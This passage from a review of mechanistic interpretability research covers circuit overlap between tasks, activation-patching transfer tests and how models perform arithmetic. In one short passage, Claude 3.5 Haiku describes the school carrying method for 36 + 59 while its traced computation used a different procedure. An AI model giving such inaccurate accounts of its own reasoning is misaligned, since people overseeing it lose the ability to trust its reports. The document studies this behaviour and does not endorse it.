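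Merging the circuits may help because the model builds an echo from parts it also uses to repeat and reverse. It may also help because it restores more of the full network, which echoes almost every string correctly. The merged circuit has roughly 28 per cent of the activations, compared with 20 for the repeating circuit alone. To show that the reversing parts matter, a researcher would have to add an equal number of other activations from the same layers to the repeating circuit and find that they help much less.

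### Are grammar and arithmetic separate?

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared ten tasks in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The question comes from neuroscience, where some people with severely impaired grammar can still do arithmetic. They kept the top 2.5 per cent of edges for each task, which gives an overlap of about 0.013 by chance. The overlaps were generally low, but higher between sums written in digits and the same sums written in words.

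They also tested whether one task's circuit could support another task. They ran the model on task $A$ but replaced everything outside task $B$'s circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt for task $A$. The score is the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean prompts that the circuit recovers. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Circuit taken from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out a sum | Verb agreement | Choice of pronoun |
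|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Spelling out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Choice of pronoun | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

The strongest result is in the first two rows, where the circuit for sums in words works as well on sums in digits as the digits circuit does, so the arithmetic circuit doesn't depend on how the numbers are written. The third row is a useful control because the model sees the same expressions but only has to write "2 * 1 + 3" as "two times one plus three". The circuit for this spelling task recovers 0.48 on sums, or 80 per cent of what the arithmetic circuit recovers, so much of the apparent arithmetic circuit may deal with reading the expression. Kisako and colleagues suspect that using a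 fixed circuit size added unnecessary edges to the spelling circuit, and the transfer was weaker when they used the smallest circuit that worked for each task.

They conclude that the circuits for language and arithmetic are largely separate. Arithmetic circuits recover almost nothing on the two grammar tasks, but the grammar circuits recover about 40 per cent as much on sums as the arithmetic circuit does. The pronoun circuit also recovers about as much on sums (0.23) as on verb agreement (0.22), so the grammar tasks don't form a close group. The table may show that different tasks mostly have different circuits, rather than that the model has one system for language and another for arithmetic.

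Kisako and colleagues also looked for shared parts in two tasks where sharing seemed most likely, because both require the model to work out a nested structure. One task was to identify which part of an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and the other was about how words are grouped in sentences such as "many students study". The two circuits recovered 0.57 and 0.69 on their own tasks, but less than 0.2 on each other's.

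These results are compatible with the heavy overlap that Li and Subramani found between addition and science questions. Both studies used EAP-IG and included Gemma 2 2B, but Li and Subramani counted whole components, while this study counted edges. Two tasks can use the same MLP block but different connections into and out of it. Tasks with low edge overlap can still depend on some of the same computation. Kisako and colleagues point out that a few shared edges can have a large effect on several tasks, and an index that counts every edge equally gives them little weight.

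### How to read an overlap figure

When the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap heavily, the shared parts are usually ones the model needs for almost any text. This can still be reuse if the claim names the step the tasks share. For example, Li and Subramani's circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B have three attention heads in common. One of these heads attends to the digits in sums, the truth values in logic problems and the names in indirect-object sentences. It may retrieve whatever the question is about in every case, which would make retrieval the shared step.

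Tasks can overlap because they share a format. With RelP, some of the highest overlaps in Li and Subramani's study were between the science questions and the question about an object's colour. The science questions require scientific knowledge and the colour question requires only the passage in the prompt, but both are multiple-choice, and the model answers with a letter. As with the yes/no answers in the evidence-weighing experiment, changing the format of one task would help to show whether the tasks share anything more.

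Low overlap at the neuron level can mean that the tasks use different computations, but it can also mean that the same computation is applied to different content, or that the model has several units that do the same job. It may also come from the tracing procedure, since Bayat Makou and colleagues got quite different edges from repeated runs on the same kind of input. The overlap between tasks is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know the overlap between repeated runs on one task, which sets a realistic maximum.

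Suppose a researcher suspects that a model adds numbers the same way whether they are written in digits or in words, and finds that the circuits for the two tasks have a neuron overlap of 0.30 (all figures here are invented). The overlap is 0.05 for random sets matched by layer and 0.40 for two runs on separate samples of digit sums, so 0.30 is high. But a task that only asks the model to copy one of the numbers has an overlap of 0.25 with the digit sums, so most of the shared neurons probably represent numbers or produce them as output. The best candidates for shared addition are the neurons that are in both sum circuits but not in the copying circuit.

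Ablating those neurons should then damage both kinds of sum and leave copying mostly intact, while ablating matched random neurons should have little effect on any of the three tasks. If copying also gets worse, the neurons are not specific to addition, however large the overlap. If only the sums get worse, the model needs the same neurons for both, but those neurons could still carry different quantities in the two formats. A researcher can test this only by moving their activations from one format to the other.

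## Moving a computation from one context to another

In a transfer test, the researcher takes an internal state from one prompt, the donor, and inserts it into another, the recipient. This is activation patching between different contexts:

1. State which step the two contexts share, and where in the model it happens.
2. Choose a donor and a recipient that both need this step, have different values, and otherwise have as little in common as possible.
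3. Before running anything, work out exactly what the model should output if the claim is right.
4. Run the donor, save the activations of the chosen part, and insert them while the model processes the recipient.
5. Repeat with donors that should produce a different output, or no change.

Suppose the donor is "thirty-six plus fifty-nine is" and the recipient is "21 + 47 =", which the model normally completes with 68. The answer after the patch depends on what the inserted state carries:

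| What the state carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing the recipient can use | 68 |
| The first number | 36 + 47 = 83 |
| The second number | 21 + 59 = 80 |
| The last digit of the sum | 65, the number ending in 5 nearest to 68 |
| The finished sum | 95 |

A patch that merely disrupts the model could produce any wrong number, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the model reuses the computation. The evidence is much stronger if the model gives the exact answer that reuse predicts.

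Controls rule out other explanations. A mismatched donor, which has different numbers, should lead to a different but equally predictable answer. If the researcher instead patches the same number of randomly chosen units, or adds a random vector of the same length, the predicted answer should not appear. A donor such as "thirty-six comes before fifty-nine" contains the same numbers without adding them. If it works equally well, the patch may be transferring the numbers rather than any part of the addition. A donor in the recipient's own format shows how well the patch could work at best.

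### One addition feature in four kinds of text

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a lookup feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* first reports it in the graph for "36+59=", then shows that it also activates on many passages without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement ended. The measurement had started at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted 45. In a spreadsheet, a cost column rose by \$8,970 from \$26,880, so the next entry should begin with 35.

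The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. *Polymer* began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. The graph for this citation contained five features from the simple sums, together with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

The researchers then replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Nine plus nine ends in 8, so we would expect this change if the feature determines only the last digit. The change is hard to explain if the model remembered the citation, because volume 36 did not come out in 1998. Suppressing the feature also changed the prediction, mostly through later features that represent the sum.

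This causal test covers only the citation. For the astronomical table and the cost column, the only evidence is that the feature was active where the model needed such a sum. The researchers found these passages by searching for text that activates the feature, so we can't tell how often the model adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 without it.

A shared feature can also contribute to different outputs. On "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, but they also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result and promote 27. Features for the type of expression favour the route through the intermediate result. The model can therefore reuse "4 + 5 gives 9" even though it outputs 9 in one context and 27 in the other.

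### Swapping the parts of a question across languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" when the question is in English, French or Chinese. The graphs suggested that the model represents three things separately: the operation (finding an antonym), the operand ("small") and the language of the answer. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three graphs.

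They tested the three parts by replacing one at a time:

| Part replaced | Where | Source of the new features | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last position | An English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | A synonym of "small" in the recipient's language |
| Operand | Early features on the word for "small" | An English prompt asking about "hot" | An antonym of "hot" in the recipient's language |
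| Language | First few layers, last position | A prompt in another language | The antonym of "small" in that language |

When a patch from an English prompt changed the answer to a Chinese question, the model still answered with a Chinese word. The patch therefore could not have moved the English prompt's finished answer, which would have been in English. It transferred the operation or the operand, and the rest of the computation, including the language of the answer, came from the Chinese prompt.

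However, swapping the operation required unnaturally strong activations. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation in the donor prompt, though about four times was enough to switch the answer in all three languages.

The swaps also leave part of the computation unexplained. The antonym features seem to help turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend, and these graphs do not show changes in attention. The shared features for "large" also often have stronger direct connections to the English word than to the French or Chinese words, so the French and Chinese words depend more on language-specific features.

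To see how general the sharing was, the researchers had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each layer, they calculated the Jaccard index of the features active in the two versions and compared it with that of unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers overlapped much more between translations. Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. The difference between the models was largest for pairs of languages that do not share an alphabet, such as English and Chinese.

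In a preliminary note from September 2025, Anthropic reported that the overlap also rises with the length of the texts, and considered two explanations. Longer texts might activate more features by accident, or the model might build a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. Comparing single sentences favoured the second explanation. The last sentences of translated paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did, while the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs shared fewer. An overlap measured on short prompts may therefore understate how much the model shares in longer texts.

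### Transferring what a program should do

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, ran larger transfer tests on models that write code. Code suits these tests because unit tests can check whether a generated program does what the researcher predicted, and the same function can be written in many programming languages.

The researchers first needed to find a place where the model stores the task. Each prompt described a function and then ended with the same formatting instruction. After the model had read the whole prompt, they blocked attention to the description. The model could then write the right program only if it had already moved the necessary information to the positions of the formatting instruction.

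Christensen and colleagues tried this on 26 models with 31 functions in each of 10 languages. The best coding models still solved a substantial share of the 310 problems. The researchers call what remains a "compiled" state. They chose the three models that did best, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B, and added RWKV-7, a recurrent network that carries everything it has read in one running state.

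The transfer tests assume that the compiled state $Z$ is roughly a sum of separate contributions from the function $f$, the language $\lambda$ and the strategy $s$, which here means iteration or recursion:

$$Z(f,\lambda,s) \approx Z_0 + Z_F(f) + Z_L(\lambda) + Z_S(s)$$

If the model's state is the sum of a part for the function and a part for the language, subtracting the state for "sum the digits in Rust" from the state for "multiply the digits in Rust" leaves only the difference between the functions. Averaging this difference over several languages and adding it to the state for "sum the digits in Java" should make the model write a Java program that multiplies digits. To show that the change carries over to a new language, the researchers left the target language, Java in this example, out of the average.

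They ran three kinds of test:

- Transport replaces one function, language or strategy with another.
- Installation starts from a prompt that leaves out, say, the function, and supplies it.
- Composition starts from a prompt that names neither the function nor the language, and adds both as separately estimated changes.

The tests used four functions on the digits of a number: their sum, their product, the sum of their squares, and the number of even digits. There were 36 trials for each test of function or language and 72 for each test that involved strategy. A trial succeeded if the program passed six unit tests and had the intended property. Python was never the recipient's language, because these models write Python by default and would often have succeeded by accident.

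Changes estimated from other languages had most of the effect of changes estimated in the recipient's own language. Combining a function with a language also worked well, but adding a strategy as a third part succeeded much less often. Pythia-6.9B, the control, showed no transfer, so adding such vectors does not produce working programs in every model. But Pythia had little training on code, so it may have failed because it lacked the skill rather than because it represents programs differently.

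The three-part test may have been harder because strategy is not fully separate from language. When the researchers took "iteration" from Haskell and added it to a Java prompt, Gemma wrote valid Java, but in a style closer to Haskell than its usual Java loop. The inserted state carried some information about how a Haskell programmer would iterate. A more accurate formula would include a term for each combination of strategy and language.

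### From one example to other languages

In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues showed the model a single program instead of a description. They then inserted the resulting state into a prompt without the example and asked for the function in a different language. The model had formed the state before the requested language appeared in its input, so the state could not have been a finished answer.

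Across four functions, the models wrote a correct program from the patched prompt in 93 per cent of the tested cases for Gemma-4-31B, 95 per cent for the other Gemma model, 98 per cent for Qwen and 100 per cent for RWKV-7. They never succeeded without the inserted state or with random noise in its place. For the three transformers, the percentages cover only language pairs for which the model could already write the program with the example blocked. Qwen's percentage covers only 177 of 360 pairs.

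The state was usually not a copy of the code. When Gemma-4-31B could see an example in the requested language, it repeated the example word for word in 39 of 40 cases. With the state inserted instead, it wrote 32 correct programs, none identical to the example. RWKV-7's state may hold much of the original text, since 35 of its 40 programs were exact copies.

Averaging the states from several donors could remove part of the function. An invented function, "kanex", adds 1 to each digit and sums the results. On Gemma-4-31B, states from single examples gave the right program in 42 of 50 cases, but the average state produced an ordinary digit sum in all ten languages. The main experiments also averaged over donors, and their four functions were all familiar, so they may overstate how well the method transfers unusual computations.

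A stricter test changed the function, the language and the wording at once. The researchers estimated modifications such as "square the result" from some functions and applied them to others, such as the largest digit or the product of the digits. This worked in 111 of 160 cases for RWKV-7, 88 for Qwen, 71 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B and 48 for Gemma-4-31B. No control produced the right function. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the program included the modification but applied it incorrectly.

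Christensen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on nine Python examples of an invented function. The stronger models could then write the function in several other languages, while Pythia learned it only in Python. But the invented functions were simple, such as counting the distinct digits in a number, so a model that could already do this in Java might only have had to learn the new name.

In a separate experiment with synthetic data, they showed that small transformers can acquire such transferable states from next-token prediction alone.

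A model may have a shared representation even when transfer fails. In the same tests on Mistral-Small-3.2, the inserted state did not override the description while the model could still read it, and blocking the description made the model much worse at coding in general. Mistral may keep the same information at other positions, or reread the description whenever it needs that information.

### Does the patch move the computation or the answer?

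*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* used transfer to study why a model can solve an arithmetic problem in one format and fail in another, using symbols, Python code and short word problems. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers identified the neurons from layer 16 onwards with the largest patching effects at the last position. They kept those that ranked highly in all three formats, which left 784 neurons for addition.

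These neurons also tended to respond to the same things in each format. The researchers labelled them by the pattern they followed, such as answers within a certain range or with a certain remainder. About 54 per cent of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, compared with 5 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels.

They then collected problems that the model solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong in symbols, up to 600 for each direction and operation. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this repaired more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. In division, it repaired about 90 per cent when the activations came from a word problem, but the results with code varied more. Copying the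 activations of the same number of random neurons repaired almost none.

The researchers conclude that most failures come from the wrong activations in a shared circuit, rather than from a separate circuit for each format. But the donor and recipient contained the same numbers, so the donor's answer was also correct for the recipient. A patch that copied this answer would have repaired the failure just as well as one that transferred an earlier step.

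Two other results from the same study suggest that the patch mostly moved a finished or nearly finished answer. A linear probe could decode the answer at the last position with more than 50 per cent accuracy from layer 19, and most of the patched layers come after that. About 79 per cent of the labels on the shared addition neurons, measured on symbolic sums, describe the result rather than the numbers being added. The formats share a representation of the answer in late layers, since neuron activations copied from a word problem can produce the right output for a symbolic sum. But the repairs do not show that the model arrives at the answer in the same way in each format.

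The study also defines a mismatched control, in which the donor has different numbers, but its discussion of the results compares only matched donors with random neurons. Counting only repairs in the mismatched control would not show whether the donor supplies an answer or the steps towards it, because both would leave the recipient wrong. It would be more informative to record whether the model gives the donor's answer and how early in the network the patch has to occur.

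A better test requires an answer that depends on the recipient prompt as well as the donor. If the patch carries only the first number from "thirty-six plus fifty-nine" into "21 + 47 =", the answer should be 83, which is the answer to neither prompt. The model would then have to add after the patch, using a number from each format. The experiment by Feucht and colleagues on months partly meets this standard, because the recipient's output was not simply the donor's answer, but the patch came after the addition.

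### How a successful transfer can mislead

A feature at six times its usual activation may push the model into a state that no ordinary text produces. In the antonym experiment, the model at least gave sensible and specific answers, with a similar threshold in all three languages, which random disruption would be unlikely to cause. The caution about the amplified Golden Gate Bridge latent still applies. One check is to vary the strength and see where the predicted answer appears. Most of the changes Christensen and colleagues made worked at the strength they measured in the donors, and the results did not depend much on the exact value. But when they estimated their "square the result" modification from sums alone, it squared products and maxima only over a limited range of strengths.

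Patching a single direction can also produce an effect that the full activation never has. The earlier two-number example showed how a dormant direction could cause this, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* found a real case in GPT-2 small. The task was again to complete "John gave a drink to". The patch was meant to make the model favour the wrong name by transferring the position of the repeated name from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. The researchers trained a direction in one MLP block to have this effect, although earlier work had found no significant role for that block.

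Patching the learned direction removed 46.7 per cent of the right name's advantage over the wrong one, but patching the entire block raised the advantage by 8 per cent. The block has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 outputs to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. The two patches had opposite effects because the learned direction combined one of these inert directions, along which the activations differed between the two sentences, with a dormant direction, along which they hardly differed but which could change the answer.

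One can check for this by removing the inert part of the direction and patching again. If the model uses the direction, the effect should hardly change. The effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent in the MLP block, but only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent for a direction in the residual stream that the researchers considered genuine. They acknowledge that the MLP result can also be described in terms of two signals about the names that normally cancel out, only one of which the patch changes. On either description, the block as a whole does not have this effect when the model runs normally.

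Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why learned directions so often have a larger effect than the whole activation. Let $\Delta$ be the donor's activation minus the recipient's, and let $w$ measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each direction. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by about

$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta)$$

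The effects of patching along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole patch, $w\cdot\Delta$. For example, if $\Delta = (3,4)$ and $w=(1,0)$, the whole patch has an effect of 3. Patching only along $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ has an effect of 4, and patching only along the perpendicular direction $(1,-2)/\sqrt5$ has an effect of −1. The first direction has a larger effect than the whole patch because it leaves out the second direction's negative effect, so it doesn't necessarily represent the concept more purely.

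A training method that rewards larger effects will tend to find such directions. In one test on film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Patching it moved the model's judgement three times as far as replacing the entire review. When they changed only the training goal, to matching the effect of replacing the entire review, most of the excess disappeared.

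Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested individual places in six small models, each place being a layer and a part of the sentence. At 4,630 of these places, patching the whole state had no reliable positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Directions trained to have a large effect still had one at 4,300 of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend also patching the whole state at the same place and reporting both effects. If only the learned direction has an effect, that effect is not evidence that the model uses that place. The comparison measures only the size of the effect, so a direction that passes this test may still represent something other than the intended concept.

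Finally, a transfer may succeed just because the donor and recipient share wording. In the main coding experiments, every prompt described a given function in exactly the same words, apart from the name of the programming language. The inserted state could therefore carry traces of that wording, and Christensen and colleagues accept that this probably raised their success rates. When they used different phrasings for donor and recipient, most transfers still worked, but fewer than before. The drop was largest when all the donors were in the recipient's programming language. Averaging over several phrasings reduced the drop, perhaps because it cancelled out what was specific to each sentence.

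## Working out what a circuit computes: algorithm, heuristics or lookup

A transfer test can show that two contexts share a step without showing what the step does. To find out what it does, a researcher has to propose a computation and check whether it accounts for the model's weights, activations and errors. Researchers have done this most completely for small networks that learn a single mathematical task.

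### A known algorithm: adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

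The trained network places each number $a$ on a circle, at an angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. It then adds the angles of the two numbers with the standard identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

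The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The attention and MLP layers do the first step, which requires multiplying one input by another. The second step needs only fixed weights, because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants for each answer.

On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The first identity gives $(-0.5)(-1) - (-0.87)(0) = 0.5$ and the second gives $(-0.87)(-1) + (-0.5)(0) = 0.87$. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. A second circle with $k = 5$ puts neighbouring numbers 150 degrees apart, so 1 and 3 score −0.87 on it. Adding the two circles' scores gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies.

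The researchers had several kinds of evidence for this account. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the network's embedding table, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the MLP neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of those five frequencies. Along those directions, $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$ explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the activations. When the researchers removed the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing uniformly (4.73). When they kept only those directions, the loss halved, so the rest of the MLP's output was slightly harming performance.

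They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of one frequency, and accuracy did not change. They checked on every possible input that the layer produces the required products, but did not explain how its neurons multiply.

Knowing the final circuit let Nanda and colleagues measure its growth during training. They tested the network with only the five frequencies left in its output, and separately with only those frequencies removed. A memorised answer should depend on all frequencies a little, so removing five should barely affect it. Training had three phases:

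1. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training pairs and did not use the five frequencies.
2. From then until about epoch 9,400, removing the frequencies did more and more damage on the training pairs, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low.
3. By about epoch 14,000, the network had lost its memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs had jumped.

For thousands of epochs, the network was developing a general procedure even though its test results looked like pure memorisation. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, removed the memorised answers. Without this or a similar penalty, the networks never generalised.

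### One task, two procedures

Similar networks can learn a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention tended to add angles as described above, which they call the Clock. Those with constant attention, which weights every position equally whatever the input, also placed numbers on circles but then took the midpoint between the points for the two numbers being added. They call this method the Pizza, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc.

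On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 6 sum to 2, and their midpoint is between the centre and 7. Other pairs that sum to 2, such as 1 and 1 or 3 and 11, also have midpoints on the line through 1 and 7, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre of the clock. For example, 4 and 10 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, but the first pair sums to 2 and the second to 8.

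The two methods therefore give different scores to an answer $c$:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues tested for this effect by reducing each network to a single circle. With one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on that difference. The Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in the reduced Pizza network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. With three circles, the Pizza network's accuracy was 91.4 per cent, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others. A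 researcher who tested only the complete networks might therefore miss the difference between the two methods. Some networks combine both.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each neuron is active for a group of answers that are close together on its circle, and the network outputs the answer that fits the largest number of active neurons. They found this pattern in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers.

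Both descriptions can be right, because an algorithm can have several implementations. Whether two networks "use the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the claim includes. The broader description predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the modulus, while the narrower one predicts which sums a network will get wrong if it has only one circle.

Researchers can also miss an algorithm by using the wrong mathematical analysis. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a more complicated method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the apparent complexity came from the analysis. Modulo a prime, every non-zero number is a power of one particular number, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so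 their product is $3^5$, which is 5. When the researchers used a transform suited to exponents, only a few frequencies remained, and the algorithm turned out to be addition on a circle, as it was for modular addition.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A language model learns ordinary addition from text, alongside everything else, so there is less reason to expect one clean procedure. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" and found that it works on the size of the answer and its last digit in parallel:

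| Path | Features on the two numbers | Lookup feature | Property of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | About 30; about 59 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Near 92 |
| Last digit | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | Ends in 5 |

Another path has intermediate precision. The paths then combine to favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This method gives the exact answer whenever the rough estimate is less than 5 away from it. It needs no separate carrying step, because the rough estimate is for the whole sum.

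To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of each group of features. Reversing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the researchers advise against reading much into the exact digits. Reversing the rough-size features affected the estimate of the sum but not the last-digit path. These results are stronger evidence for two separable paths than for the exact label of any one feature.

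When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the sum on its own. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that this was separate from how it learned to add. A model's description of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of which procedure it used.

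The lookup step has a mathematical explanation. Before its threshold, a feature that takes input directly from two numbers $x$ and $y$ has a total input of the form $u(x) + v(y)$. Suppose one wanted such a feature to be active exactly when the sum is 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. But

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)]$$

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. So no feature can detect a sum in one step, and neither can an ordinary neuron with a simple threshold. The model must use an intermediate step, but this argument doesn't show that the step has to be a lookup table. The multiplications in the Clock method would also work. Transcoders tend to produce features for specific cases, so the graph may make the step look more like a table than it is.

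The structure extends beyond this one sum. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and examined the fixed weights between the features involved. Most of the connections made sense, and they ran in the same order, from features of one number to lookup features to features of the sum. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

### Neurons that apply partial rules

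Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a similar conclusion by studying individual neurons. They tested four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, on arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later MLP blocks were enough to keep faithfulness high.

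Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. One of them is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the rules into five types:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result falls within an interval | Result between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | First number is even |
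| Digit pattern | The digits fit a template | Tens digit of the result is 6 |
| Identical numbers | The two numbers are equal | In subtraction, favours 0 |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four values (division only) | Result is 4, 5 or 7 |

Each neuron raises the score of 158 only slightly, but many do so at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They placed 91 per cent of the important neurons in at least one type of heuristic.

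That figure depends on a fairly loose criterion. If a rule covered n sums, a neuron counted as matching it when at least 60 per cent of the neuron's n strongest responses were to those sums. For a rule that covers one sum in fifteen, this is far above chance. But "first number is even" covers half of all sums, so an unrelated neuron would overlap by about 50 per cent, and one with a mild preference for even first numbers could pass.

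The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covers from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other sums. The researchers then removed, for each sum, neurons whose rules applied to it. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 applicable neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested.

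In a comparison of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the neurons whose rules matched the sum together gave slightly weaker support to the right answer when the model failed. The incorrect answers had slightly more matching neurons on average, so a lack of matching rules doesn't appear to explain the errors.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began instead with how models represent a number. They propose that a model stores $a$ as a combination of

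$$a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10 \text{ and } 100$$

The first term grows with the number and the others trace circles, so together they form a helix. The model would then add two numbers using one rotation for each period, as in the Clock method. Restricting the representation to these few dimensions preserved much of the models' performance.

For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 puts 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, or 180 after one full turn, which corresponds to a last digit of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, and their sum of 342 corresponds to 95. This second circle is enough in principle, but 94 and 96 score 0.998 on it, against 1 for 95, so even slight noise would make them hard to tell apart. On the circle with period 10, 94 and 96 score only 0.81. The path through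 these circles therefore resembles the two paths in Claude, with period 100 giving the approximate sum and period 10 the last digit.

The two accounts can describe the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's input is a number's position on the circle with period 5, measured along the direction for remainder 4. This input is 1 for numbers with that remainder, 0.31 for numbers with remainder 0 or 3, and negative for the rest. If the neuron's threshold is 0.5, it activates only for remainder 4, and Nikankin and colleagues would label it a remainder heuristic. Ameisen and colleagues note that some of their features resemble neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with thresholded waves of this kind.

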